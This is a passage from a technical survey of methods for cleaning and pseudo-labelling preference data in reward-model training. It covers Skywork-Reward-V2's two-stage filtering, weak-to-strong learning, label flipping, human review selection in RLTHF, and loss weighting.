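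They also repeated the procedure, using each new model to label the next round's pairs. The later models agreed less with the human labels but picked better summaries from sets of 64. A test on old human comparisons can therefore miss improvements on the answers that a reward model will score.

### Methods since 2025

Many datasets contain only one answer per prompt, such as the example answers that developers use to teach a language model to follow instructions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, pseudo-label single answers as good or bad according to whether their score is above or below a cut-off δ. They estimate how the scores of chosen and rejected answers are distributed in the labelled pairs, and pick the δ that minimises the expected share of mistakes:

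R(δ) = P(good) · P(score < δ | chosen) + P(bad) · P(score > δ | rejected)

This cut-off decides which label an answer gets, so even answers close to it enter training. To limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, Lee and colleagues start with all the weight on the labelled pairs and gradually reduce that weight to the pairs' share of the data. In one experiment with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single answers, that share was about 3%.

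In that experiment, the new method gave a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters a win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects for their length. The best competing method reached 19.1% with ten times as many labelled pairs. The semi-supervised reward modelling of He and colleagues reached 14.9% with 611 pairs, below the 17.0% of plain DPO. On Llama3-8B with 611 pairs, the new method lost its advantage, as both semi-supervised methods scored about 15%.

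Some of the gain on Mistral may come from the added text itself. Lee and colleagues show a trained model adopting the numbered steps used in one of the single answers, a guide to sewing on a button. A model can pick up this layout from good examples without learning much about which of two answers people prefer.

A cut-off shared by all prompts has a further weakness, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *PerSPL* with one pair that scores 101 and 100 and another that scores 1 and 0. Both rankings are correct, but a cut-off of 50 would label both answers in the first pair good and both in the second bad. Xu and colleagues add a penalty equal to the square of each pair's average score, which pulls the averages towards zero. Ideally, both pairs then score 0.5 and −0.5.

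PerSPL learns a separate preference for each user from a few labelled pairs, and converts scores into probabilities with a curve fitted to that user's labels. It labels an answer good if its probability is above a threshold τ and bad if it is below 1 − τ, and leaves out the rest. τ is between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the dataset.

On HelpSteer2 and Reddit summaries, adding pseudo-labelled answers without the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users who had taken part in training. Adding them with it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. In a test with simulated users and a fifth of the labels flipped, the gain was 3.2 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same language models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they all came from other models. PerSPL also uses the frozen internal representations of a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so these results don't show that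 a few labels and a pool of answers are enough on their own.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) keeps the existing labels and uses pseudo-labels only to decide how far to trust them. A small network gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on the two scores implied by the language model being trained. To train this network without clean labels, the researchers translate the English prompts into Chinese and back, leaving the answers unchanged. They adjust the network so that the language model's preference on a retranslated prompt matches its preference on the original. They count only preferences with a probability of at least 0.60.

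Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random and compared the average weights of correct and flipped pairs:

| Labels flipped | Summaries, correct | Summaries, flipped | Dialogues, correct | Dialogues, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the network could barely distinguish the two groups. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to those of plain DPO on about 61% of summary prompts at all three noise levels. On dialogues, the resulting model won 65% and 74% of comparisons at the two lower noise levels. At the highest level it won 41%, lost 17% and tied on the rest.

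The researchers also replaced the network with a fixed weight equal to p, the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. This is a soft form of consistency filtering because a pair counts for less as p falls. On summaries with 30% of labels flipped, the fixed weight did as well as the network, with a win rate of 61.5% compared with the network's 61.1%. With 40% flipped, the fixed weight's win rate was only 49.4%, while the network's was still 61.1%. Both methods use the existing label, so they can respond to uniform flips that Gao and colleagues' threshold could not detect.

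The best threshold varied between settings. On summaries with 20% flips, thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 produced win rates of 54.6%, 61.6% and 50.9%, but with 30% flips all three were close to 61%. Qu and colleagues chose 0.60 using the same results they report, so their main figures are probably slightly too high.

### When a model can beat its labeller

The final Llama3-8B model of He and colleagues scored 15 points higher than the model that wrote its first pseudo-labels. A student, meaning a model trained on another model's labels, can therefore outperform the teacher that wrote them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong learning when the student is more capable than the teacher from the start.

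Let m be the share of pairs that the teacher labels correctly. Let k be the share of those on which the student is wrong, and c the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. Then:

student accuracy = m(1 − k) + (1 − m)c

The student is more accurate than the teacher if (1 − m)c is greater than mk, which means that more than half of the student's disagreements with the teacher must be over labels the teacher got wrong. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, c has to be more than four times k. A student that reproduces every label can't do better than its teacher, and one that departs from the labels at random does worse.

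This condition is easy to meet when labeling errors are random, because a reward model trained on enough data still ranks the better answer first. It therefore corrects most of the raters' mistakes and introduces few of its own. Preference data contains many random errors, and the reward models of Afsharrad and colleagues were fairly robust to them.

A trained model makes repeatable errors, so a student trained on its labels can improve on it only if the errors are harder to learn than the correct rule. Suppose the teacher prefers correct arithmetic except when the wrong answer has headings, which happens in a fifth of the pairs. A student that cannot detect headings will learn to prefer correct arithmetic, because most of the labels favour it. A student that can detect both headings and correct arithmetic can fit every label, including the wrong ones. A more capable student can therefore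 do worse unless training stops before it learns the exceptions.

The biased teacher in *ABC-Align* shows how the condition can fail. A student that scores answers with the same kind of weighted sum can reproduce the teacher's rankings exactly, so c and k are both zero. Preferences for length or formatting probably behave similarly, because language models detect both easily. A confidence threshold gives little protection if the teacher is most confident when one answer is much longer.

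When a threshold limits training to confident pairs, what the student learns from them must also carry over to the rest. Suppose a teacher labels 95% of the confident half of a pool correctly and 65% of the other half, or 80% overall. A student that matches the teacher on the first half and reaches 75% on the second gets 85% overall. If the second half concerns a subject that never appears in the first, the student is unlikely to improve there. The smaller gains that Xu and colleagues measured with answers from unfamiliar language models fit this pattern.

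Llama3-8B probably met both conditions because its earlier training on text had already taught it much of what separates good answers from bad, and 43,750 labels were too few for it to make full use of that knowledge. Its score of 83.7% with four times as many labels supports this explanation. If so, pseudo-labels could help without adding new facts, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would gain less from them.

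Lee and colleagues report a toy experiment in which the shorter of two words is the better one and half of the labels are swapped. Their method reached 75.7% accuracy with ten labelled pairs and 56.3% with a hundred. A model cannot learn which word is better from labels that are right exactly half the time, so the 75.7% result must come from something other than the labels.

Consistency filtering gives the student more accurate labels than pseudo-labelling does, but the remaining errors are ones the filtering model also makes. If the student starts from the same language model and learns from similar data, it may well learn those errors easily too.

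## The two-model filter of Skywork-Reward-V2

A second reward model can catch some of the wrong labels that a filtering model misses, if it makes different mistakes. Liu and colleagues used two reward models this way to build the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2. They believe the dataset was the largest curated set of preference pairs at the time. In Stage 1, people and LLM judges label about a million pairs over eight rounds. In Stage 2, reward models and LLM judges sort the remaining tens of millions without human involvement.

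### The pool and the seed pairs

Liu and colleagues first tried to generate new answers to the prompts in their pool of published pairs, but this was impractical at such a scale. They used language models to sort the prompts into categories, and estimated that 40% seek information, 33% concern programming, 11% ask for advice and 7.5% are mathematical. About three quarters of the pairs have an objective answer, and over 95% are in English.

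Before each round, the researchers removed duplicates and any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt from the benchmarks they planned to use. They counted two entries as duplicates only if the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer were all the same, so two copies of a pair with opposite labels could both stay in the pool. A plain agreement filter resolves such contradictions, because a reward model's ranking can match only one of the two labels.

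Every pair that people had originally labelled went to Stage 1, so the Stage 2 labels came from language models or automatic rules. Any bias common to language models could therefore affect many of these labels.

Stage 1 starts from about 80,000 seed pairs, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues had selected from public datasets to train an earlier series of reward models (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). Accounts differ on how carefully these pairs had been checked. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), which reuses the set, describes it as having some human verification. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier series' training data as mostly unfiltered human preferences and automatically curated synthetic pairs. In the new pipeline, annotators verified part of the seed set by hand and LLM judges checked the rest.

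### Stage 1: eight rounds of labelling

Before anyone labels a pair, language models write a short description of it. The description covers the task category, whether the question is objective, how controversial it is, the qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for choosing between the two answers. For the Schrödinger's cat pair, the guideline might be that using the right physical term matters more than detail. People who checked 500 descriptions accepted 96% of the categories, 91% of the controversy levels and 87% of the objectivity labels, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

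Annotators correct the description and then decide which answer is better. They give priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, and discard a pair if they cannot decide. The pairs they verify form the gold set, which Liu and colleagues put at fewer than 500,000 pairs. LLM judges label the silver set. Each round then has three steps:

1. The researchers train a reward model on the silver set and keep the saved version that ranks the most gold pairs correctly. This is the best reward model.
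2. They look for gold pairs that this model ranks wrongly or with little confidence, and search the unverified pool for similar pairs.
3. LLM judges label the pairs found in the search, which then join the silver set. Newly verified human labels join the gold set.

The researchers trained the model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. After each round, they also ran it on a separate set of human-labelled pairs as a sanity check, but the result did not affect the next round.

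The number of pool pairs to look for depends on p, the probability that the best reward model gives to the label of a gold pair:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the model ranks a gold pair wrongly, the search returns up to eight similar pairs from the pool. If the model ranks it correctly, the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives 4 for p = 0.6 and 1 for p = 0.9. Because of the rounding, even a gold pair with p = 0.99 brings in one new pair.

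Suppose the gold set has 1,000 pairs, and the model ranks 200 of them wrongly and 800 correctly with p = 0.82. The searches return eight pairs for each wrong ranking and two for each correct one, so each group brings in 1,600 pairs. If no pair is returned twice, a fifth of the gold set therefore determines half of the pairs the judges label next.

The search measures similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Liu and colleagues embed the prompt together with the description. The answers affect the similarity only through the description, so two pairs can match closely even if their rejected answers fail for different reasons.

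Mistakes in the gold set also affect retrieval. Suppose an annotator wrongly marks the "entanglement" answer about Schrödinger's cat as chosen. A reward model that correctly prefers "superposition" gives this label a p below 0.5, so the rule counts the pair as a model error and retrieves eight similar pairs. While the model still prefers the correct answer, the wrong label influences the search more than most correct labels do.

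### How gold examples guide the judges

For each pair the judges label, a second search finds similar pairs in the gold set. Up to eight of them go into the judge's prompt, with their verified labels and corrected descriptions, as examples of how people decided similar cases. The rest of the prompt repeats the annotators' guidelines, without the parts about consulting language models or, for judges with no web access, searching the web.

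Liu and colleagues started with judges such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and later added models that could search the web. Their relabelling test, the source of the earlier figures for unaided judges and people, used the gold set. It also shows how much human guidance helps the judges. The table gives the share of verified labels that each method matched:

| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
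|---|---|---|
| LLM judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLM judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLM judges with human curation and retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Retrieval adds six or seven points, and the full method comes closer to the verified labels than people do without tools. But the test probably overstates how well the full method works, because the retrieved examples come from the gold set, which also contains the test pairs. A judge that sees a near copy of a test pair, with its verified label, has an easier task than one that labels a pair from the pool. The paper doesn't mention any step to keep near copies out of the prompt.

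Agreement with the gold labels is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. When making these labels, annotators could consult language models, including several later used as judges. If GPT-4o persuaded an annotator of a false claim, a GPT-4o judge that repeats the claim is counted as correct. The comparison also puts people without tools at a disadvantage, because the labels they had to match were made with tools.

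### Stage 2: two rules for keeping a pair

For Stage 2, Liu and colleagues train the gold reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They also keep the best reward model from Stage 1 and describe two rules for deciding which labels to trust.

Under the fallback rule, a pair stays without further checks if the best reward model gives its existing label a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, the LLM judges decide, with similar gold pairs in their prompts, as in Stage 1.

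The gold-model rule keeps a pair only if its label matches the preference of the gold reward model and that of at least one of the best reward model and the judges. About five million pairs passed this way without new descriptions or new labels. The judges need a description, so these pairs presumably passed because the label matched both reward models' preferences.

The fallback rule keeps every label that the best reward model or the judges support. The gold-model rule keeps the same labels except those that the gold reward model rejects. Liu and colleagues do not say how they divided the pool between the rules. Stage 1 supplied about one million of the final 26 million pairs. If the gold-model rule supplied only the five million, the gold reward model did not filter the other 20 million.

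The Schrödinger's cat pair shows what the veto does. Suppose the best reward model scores the long, false answer 0.18 points above the correct one, while the gold reward model scores the correct answer 0.4 points higher. If the existing label marks the correct answer as chosen, the pair goes through the rules as follows:

- Fallback rule: the best reward model gives the label a p of 0.46, so the pair goes to the judges. If gold examples about precise physical terms help them pick the correct answer, the pair stays.
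- Gold-model rule: the gold reward model gives the label a p of 0.60 and the judges agree, so the pair stays.

If the label instead marks the false answer as chosen, the outcomes differ:

- Fallback rule: the best reward model gives the label a p of 0.54, so the wrong label stays and the judges never see it.
- Gold-model rule: the gold reward model gives the label a p of 0.40, so the pair drops out whatever the other checks say.

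Had the gold reward model also preferred the longer answer, the gold-model rule would have discarded the correct label and kept the wrong one.

For a larger example, take 1,000 pairs, 75% of which have the right label. Let both reward models rank 80% of the pairs correctly and let the judges be right on 93%, their agreement rate on objective gold pairs. If all the errors are independent, the rules give these results:

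| Filter | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Accuracy of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 75% |
| Best reward model alone | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| Fallback rule | 740 | 64 | 92% |
| Both reward models, no judges | 480 | 10 | 98% |
| Gold-model rule | 592 | 13 | 98% |

Under the fallback rule, the judges restore about 140 correct labels that the best reward model rejected, along with 14 wrong ones. The rule therefore keeps many more pairs than the model alone at about the same accuracy. Most of its errors (50 of 64) are on pairs that are not sent to the judges. The gold reward model's veto removes four fifths of those errors, but also a fifth of the correct labels.

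The paper's appendix audits a simpler procedure that keeps a pair if both reward models agree with its label and flips the label if they do not. This procedure does not use the judges, so the audit gives evidence about the two reward models but does not measure how accurate either Stage 2 rule is.

### The result, its release and later pipelines

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs, kept 26 million in the curated set and left out the other 14 million. They released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained seven on the curated pairs alone, and an experimental eighth on the curated pairs plus some of the leftover pairs with their labels flipped.

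It is less clear whether the preference pairs are public. The paper describes licence, attribution and usage files for the dataset, which suggests that the researchers meant to share it. Liu and colleagues advertised the reward models on the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and readers there asked whether the preference data would also be released. As of May 2026, the page showed no reply. Without the data, outsiders can test the reward models but cannot check a sample of the kept labels.

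Some later pipelines also drop pairs on which a label and a model disagree, but they use different checks. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* used one large language model to evaluate each pair against task-specific criteria, and discarded the pair if the model's choice contradicted the existing label. About 109,000 pairs remained, from sources that included the 2024 Skywork seed pairs.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark built from AI agents' attempts at multi-step tasks. A panel of LLM judges scores every attempt, and a separate judging pass then compares the two attempts in each pair directly. A pair stays in the benchmark only if this comparison agrees with the order of the scores. No model that generated attempts also judged them, which removes one source of shared error.

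*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored open preference datasets with a single reward model, FsfairX. A Skywork reward model, tried on two of the datasets, produced larger positive margins but also more strongly negative outliers. The choice of reward model therefore partly determines which labels look badly wrong. None of these three projects combines a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs with a second reward model.

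### Why the second model has to make different mistakes

Using two learners to make up for scarce labels is older than reward models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify web pages when only a few had labels. They divided the evidence about each page into two "views", the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. They assumed that a learner could learn the task from either view alone, given enough labelled pages. In co-training, they trained a separate learner on each view and used each learner's predictions on unlabelled pages to enlarge the other's training set.

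Suppose two learners are trained to find the web pages of university courses, one using the text of links and the other using the text of the pages. The first learner labels a page as a course page because a link to it says "Physics 101 syllabus". The page contains the phrase "problem set", which the second learner has not yet associated with courses, so it can learn that association from the label. Some links are misleading and lead to wrong labels. If the pages behind them have little else in common, these errors act like random noise in the second learner's training data, and more data averages them out. If both learners used the links, they would tend to mislabel the same pages and reinforce each other's mistakes.

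The reward models in Stage 2 do not train each other, but their value as a joint filter depends on the same condition. Return to labels that are 75% accurate and two reward models that each rank 80% of pairs correctly, and keep a pair only if both agree with its label. Assume for simplicity that the models' errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. The result then depends on how many of the first model's mistakes the second one repeats:

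| Mistakes the second model repeats | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right | Right labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 49% | 98% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 30% |
| 80% | 61% | 93% | 24% |
| 100% | 65% | 92% | 20% |

If the second model makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, adding it doesn't change the result. The share of wrong labels among the kept pairs falls from 8% to 2% when the two models' errors are independent. The filter then also discards more correct labels, because it drops a correctly labeled pair whenever either model is wrong about it.

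### How independent the two models are

Liu and colleagues' two reward models read the same prompt and the same two answers, so they do not have separate views. They differ mainly in their training labels, which came from people for the gold reward model and from LLM judges for the best reward model. This difference could keep the models from sharing some errors, such as those caused by an annotator's lapse of attention in the gold set or by a bias peculiar to the judges in the silver set.

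But the gold set influences both models. The gold reward model trains only on the gold set, which is also used to select the best reward model from the saved versions. This selection has only a weak influence, because all the saved versions have already learned from silver labels. The gold set affects the best reward model more strongly through the judges' prompts, since each silver label may depend on up to eight gold examples and the model trains on those labels. Under the retrieval rule, mistakes on gold pairs also determine which pairs enter the silver set.

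If the annotators tend to prefer the more detailed answer to physics questions, even when a shorter one is more accurate, the gold reward model learns this preference directly. The judges' gold examples also favour detail, so the judges label similar pairs the same way and the best reward model learns the preference too. When the researchers compare saved versions on the gold set, those that favour detail score higher. In Stage 2, a pair whose label wrongly favours a long answer about physics could then pass both reward models, and the judges would probably have approved it as well.

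The best reward model learned from the judges' labels, so the judges are not an independent check on it either. The gold-model rule accepts support from either the judges or the best reward model, but if that model reproduced the judges' verdicts exactly, having both would add nothing. Requiring the gold reward model to agree is therefore sensible, because it is the only one of the three that learned directly from human decisions.

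Language models influenced even those decisions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 helped write the descriptions and served as judges, and the annotators could also consult them. To save time, the annotators could start from a language model's assessment of whether an objective answer was correct. They read the answers themselves and made the final decision, which should catch many mistakes, but a plausible error common to several of these models could survive. The same error might already be in the pool's labels, since language models produced many of those too.

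The gold reward model is probably also weaker on subjective pairs, which make up about a quarter of the pool. Annotators gave these pairs low priority and discarded the ones they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences, so the gold reward model may treat a defensible minority choice as a labeling error.

In the appendix's audit, two older Skywork reward models, both trained on the 2024 seed collection, did no better together than the stronger one alone. The gold and best reward models did slightly better together than the gold model alone, which indirectly suggests that their mistakes overlap but are not identical.

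A direct test of whether the two reward models make independent errors would need new pairs, labelled by careful people who did not work on the gold set or consult the same language models. If each model ranked 20% of those pairs wrongly, both would be wrong on about 4% of the pairs if their errors were independent, and on 20% if their errors overlapped completely. The audit reports how often people agreed with the filter's decisions, but not how often the two models were wrong on the same pair.

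## What to do with pairs on which label and model disagree

In the running example, where the labels are 75% accurate and the model 80%, the two disagree on 350 of every 1,000 pairs. The label is right on 150 of those and the model on 200. Developers have four options for the 350 pairs:

| Option | Effect on the 350 pairs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 200 wrong and 150 right labels leave the data | The remaining pairs teach the same things |
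| Flip their labels | 200 labels become right and 150 become wrong | The model is more accurate than the labels |
| Send them to a judge or a person | The labels become as accurate as the checker | The checker is right on more than 57% of these pairs, and developers can afford it |
| Give them less weight | All 350 stay, with less influence on training | Some measure can tell useful pairs from harmful ones |

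### What dropping loses

Dropping the pairs on which label and model disagree removes those that would have changed the model most. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference. A kept pair with p = 0.95 has a gradient of size 0.05, while a dropped pair with p = 0.30 would have had one of size 0.70, whether its label is right or wrong.

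Suppose p is 0.95 on every kept pair and 0.30 on every dropped one. The 600 correct labels that the filter keeps then have a combined pull of 30. The 150 correct labels that it drops would have had a combined pull of 105, and the 200 wrong labels that it drops would have had 140. The filter therefore removes more than three times as much useful pull as it keeps, but it removes an even larger amount of harmful pull.

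These figures apply to a model that starts with the filter's own scores. A new reward model starts with p near 0.5 on most pairs, so even easy pairs teach it a lot at first. If two answers are almost identical, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, most changes to the model move both scores together, so the pair may teach the model slowly even when p is low.

Results conflict on whether difficult pairs are worth keeping when language models are trained with DPO. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), models with four different architectures performed better when trained without difficult pairs. Removing those pairs mattered much more than the order of the easy ones. Difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in a smaller, higher-quality dataset, so wrong labels probably explain part of the damage, but not all of it.

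*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping the hard pairs but training on them differently. In UltraFeedback and a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, roughly half of the pairs have answers whose ratings differ by less than one point, so discarding them all would lose a lot of data. The method uses DPO on the easy pairs and trains the model only to imitate the chosen answer on the hard ones. Imitation does little harm if the label on a near tie is wrong, because the two answers are about equally good. The method doesn't directly apply to reward models, because they output scores instead of text.

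Dropping these pairs also removes minority preferences. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes and some from differences in taste, and a filter cannot distinguish the two.

Filtering discards minority preferences even when the reward model represents a split among readers correctly. If 70% of careful readers prefer the more detailed answer, a model trained on all their labels learns a p of 0.70 for that answer, but filtering with it still drops every label that favours the concise one. Flipping those labels would be worse, because it would record them as preferences for the detailed answer.

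### When flipping works

A flip is correct if the label was wrong and the model right. If their errors are independent, the share of correct flips is:

correct flips = m(1 − a) / (m(1 − a) + a(1 − m))

The model is right on more than half of the disagreements exactly when its accuracy, m, is greater than the labels' accuracy, a. This holds even if their errors are not independent. If both are wrong on a fraction e of all pairs, then only the label is wrong on a fraction 1 − a − e, and only the model is wrong on a fraction 1 − m − e. The first fraction is larger whenever m > a, whatever the value of e.

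With independent errors and labels that are 75% right, flipping gives these results:

| Model accuracy | Pairs on which label and model disagree | Flips that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 44% |
| 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 80% | 35% | 57% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 95% | 28% | 86% |

Flipping every label that disagrees with the model gives the same result as pseudo-labelling the whole pool. Every label then matches the model's ranking, and the original labels no longer contribute anything.

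Developers can limit the damage by flipping a label only when the model is confident in the other answer. Suppose the model is calibrated and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. The odds that a flip is correct are then the model's odds for the other answer divided by the label's odds of being right, which are 3 to 1 here. A flip is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only if the model gives the other answer a probability above 0.75. A 90% chance of being right requires a probability of 0.964, or a margin of −3.3 on the existing label.

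By the same calculation, a plain agreement filter drops many labels that are more likely right than wrong. The model gave the physicist's correct label on the Schrödinger's cat pair a p of 0.46. The odds that such a label is right are 3 × 0.46/0.54, or about 2.6 to 1, yet the filter discards it. On the arithmetic pair whose label marked 398 as chosen, p was 0.18, and flipping the label would have a 60% chance of being correct.

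Liu and colleagues saw further gains when they flipped pairs from their discarded pool, but the idea is older than their pipeline.

### An early test of flipping and softening labels

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested flipping labels on HH-RLHF without a gold set. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though the models had trained on those labels.

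They sorted preferences into incorrect, ambiguous and strong, and gave an example of each. The last column below shows 1 − p, calculated from the mean margin.

| Class | What the label prefers | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | A brief remark over a paragraph of advice on studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| Ambiguous | One question about a running routine over another | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.499 |
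| Strong | Refusing to reveal a singer's home address over offering it | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The standard deviation was stable for pairs in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. It measures only how much the random training order affects the margin. All ten models were trained on the same labels, so a small standard deviation does not rule out a shared error.

The researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set to check whether the mean margin identifies wrong labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54.4% of those with means near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. If GPT-4 was right, flipping the labels on the lowest 500 would correct about 84% of them. Flipping every pair below zero would correct a smaller share, because labels just below zero are about as likely to be right as wrong.

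Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two, which contained near ties, produced models with about 50% accuracy. The other six produced much better models, but the highest tenth, which contained the easiest pairs, did not produce the best one.

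Flipping all the labels in the two lowest tenths made the models trained on them more accurate. The researchers took this as further confirmation that those labels were noisy, but the improvement almost follows from the previous result. Flipping every label in a training set reverses the scores a model learns from it, so if the original model ranked 40% of validation pairs correctly, the new one would rank about 60% correctly.

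They also softened labels with a technique called label smoothing. It treats each label as having a small probability α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 1 − α. With α = 0.1, training stops widening the margin once it reaches about 2.2, which limits the damage from a wrong label. Smoothing also helped on the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss on those pairs quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to the model learning superficial patterns.

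In the full comparison, the result depended on who had labelled the test pairs. Ordinary training scored higher on the original human labels than methods that flipped or softened suspect training labels, but those methods were more stable on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 and people agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training overfits errors in the human labels. That is plausible, but the results would look similar if flipping had moved the models away from human preferences and towards GPT-4's.

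Language models trained against the corrected reward models also gave clearly safer answers to harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement in helpfulness. GPT-4-turbo judged the answers, so this test has the same weakness. The researchers say that flipping and smoothing work only if developers can identify the noisy labels accurately.

### Sending selected pairs to people

Human reviewers can correct a pair without relying on the label or the model, but they are too slow to check every disagreement in a pool of millions of pairs.

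Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the reward model's margins to choose a small share of pairs for review:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, and developers train a reward model on those labels.
2. They sort the same pairs by margin, from highest to lowest, and find two sharp bends in the resulting curve. Labels before the first bend, the "elbow", are mostly right. Labels after the second, the "knee", are much less reliable.
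3. They reverse the sign of the margin at the elbow to find the "reflection point". If the elbow is at 3, the reflection point is at −3. They flip the labels of pairs with even lower margins without asking anyone.
4. People label a batch of pairs, starting from the reflection point.
5. Developers train the next reward model on several copies of each human-labelled pair, together with machine-labelled pairs from a safe distance above the knee. They then return to step 2.

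The procedure combines three of the four options. It flips the labels on the most extreme disagreements, sends others to people, and leaves the pairs around the knee out of the next round's training. It works best on a random quarter of the data, and the final reward model then labels the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the dataset, the reward model reached 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the dataset. The gain per human label on HH-RLHF was 15.9 times as large as when people labelled randomly chosen pairs. On the summaries, it was 5.3 times as large.

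Another test shows which parts of the method mattered. It used slightly fewer human labels and measured accuracy after five rounds:

| Method | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without extra copies or the safe distance | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the model learned almost nothing from its own corrections. Adding human labels barely helped when they appeared only once among many uncorrected machine labels.

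However, these accuracy figures measure agreement with labels altered using a reward model, not with the raters' original choices. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label to which it gave a negative margin. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the summaries. They treated the altered labels as the truth in all their experiments, and also used them as the "human" labels supplied during the procedure.

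Flipping every negative margin makes all the labels match one reward model's ranking, so an accuracy of 89.6% mostly means that one reward model learned to imitate another. These rankings are easier to learn than human choices because they contain no careless errors or differences in taste. The simulated reviewers were also perfectly consistent on the difficult pairs, where real people disagree most. Xu and colleagues say that real annotators' mistakes would be mixed in with the pairs their method selects and would likely spread through later rounds. The labelling savings of 93% to 94% are therefore probably overstated, and they leave out the full set of human labels the researchers needed to define the ground truth.

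The researchers support the flips with a test on language models trained with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each model's answers against those of the same model before DPO. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. The full RLTHF method reached 58.1% and 62.3%. These results are better evidence for the method than its accuracy figures, because the judge did not use the altered labels. However, they reflect only one language model's preferences, and the gain from flipping on summaries is small.

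### Giving pairs less weight

Weighting multiplies each pair's loss by a number, so a doubtful pair can stay in the data with less influence. The simplest weight is p itself, which Qu and colleagues tested. If the weight is held fixed during an update, the pull on the margin becomes p(1 − p). A pair with p = 0.30 then has a pull of 0.21 instead of 0.70, still more than four times that of a pair with p = 0.95. The pull is strongest near ties, where it reaches 0.25. Because the weight depends only on p, a hard pair with a correct label and a mislabelled pair get the same weight if their p is the same.

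Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, set weights by their effect on a small trusted set. The total training loss is the sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of pair i and cannot be negative. They look for the weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on the trusted pairs. All weights start at 1, and the procedure then repeats three steps:

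1. Train the reward model for part of a run with the current weights.
2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the trusted pairs. This derivative, taken through the training process itself, is called a metagradient.
3. Raise the weights that would have lowered that loss and reduce those that would have raised it.

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single training step with learning rate η. Let gᵢ be the gradient of pair i's loss and g* the gradient of the average loss on the trusted pairs:

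change in trusted loss per unit of wᵢ = −η (gᵢ · g*)

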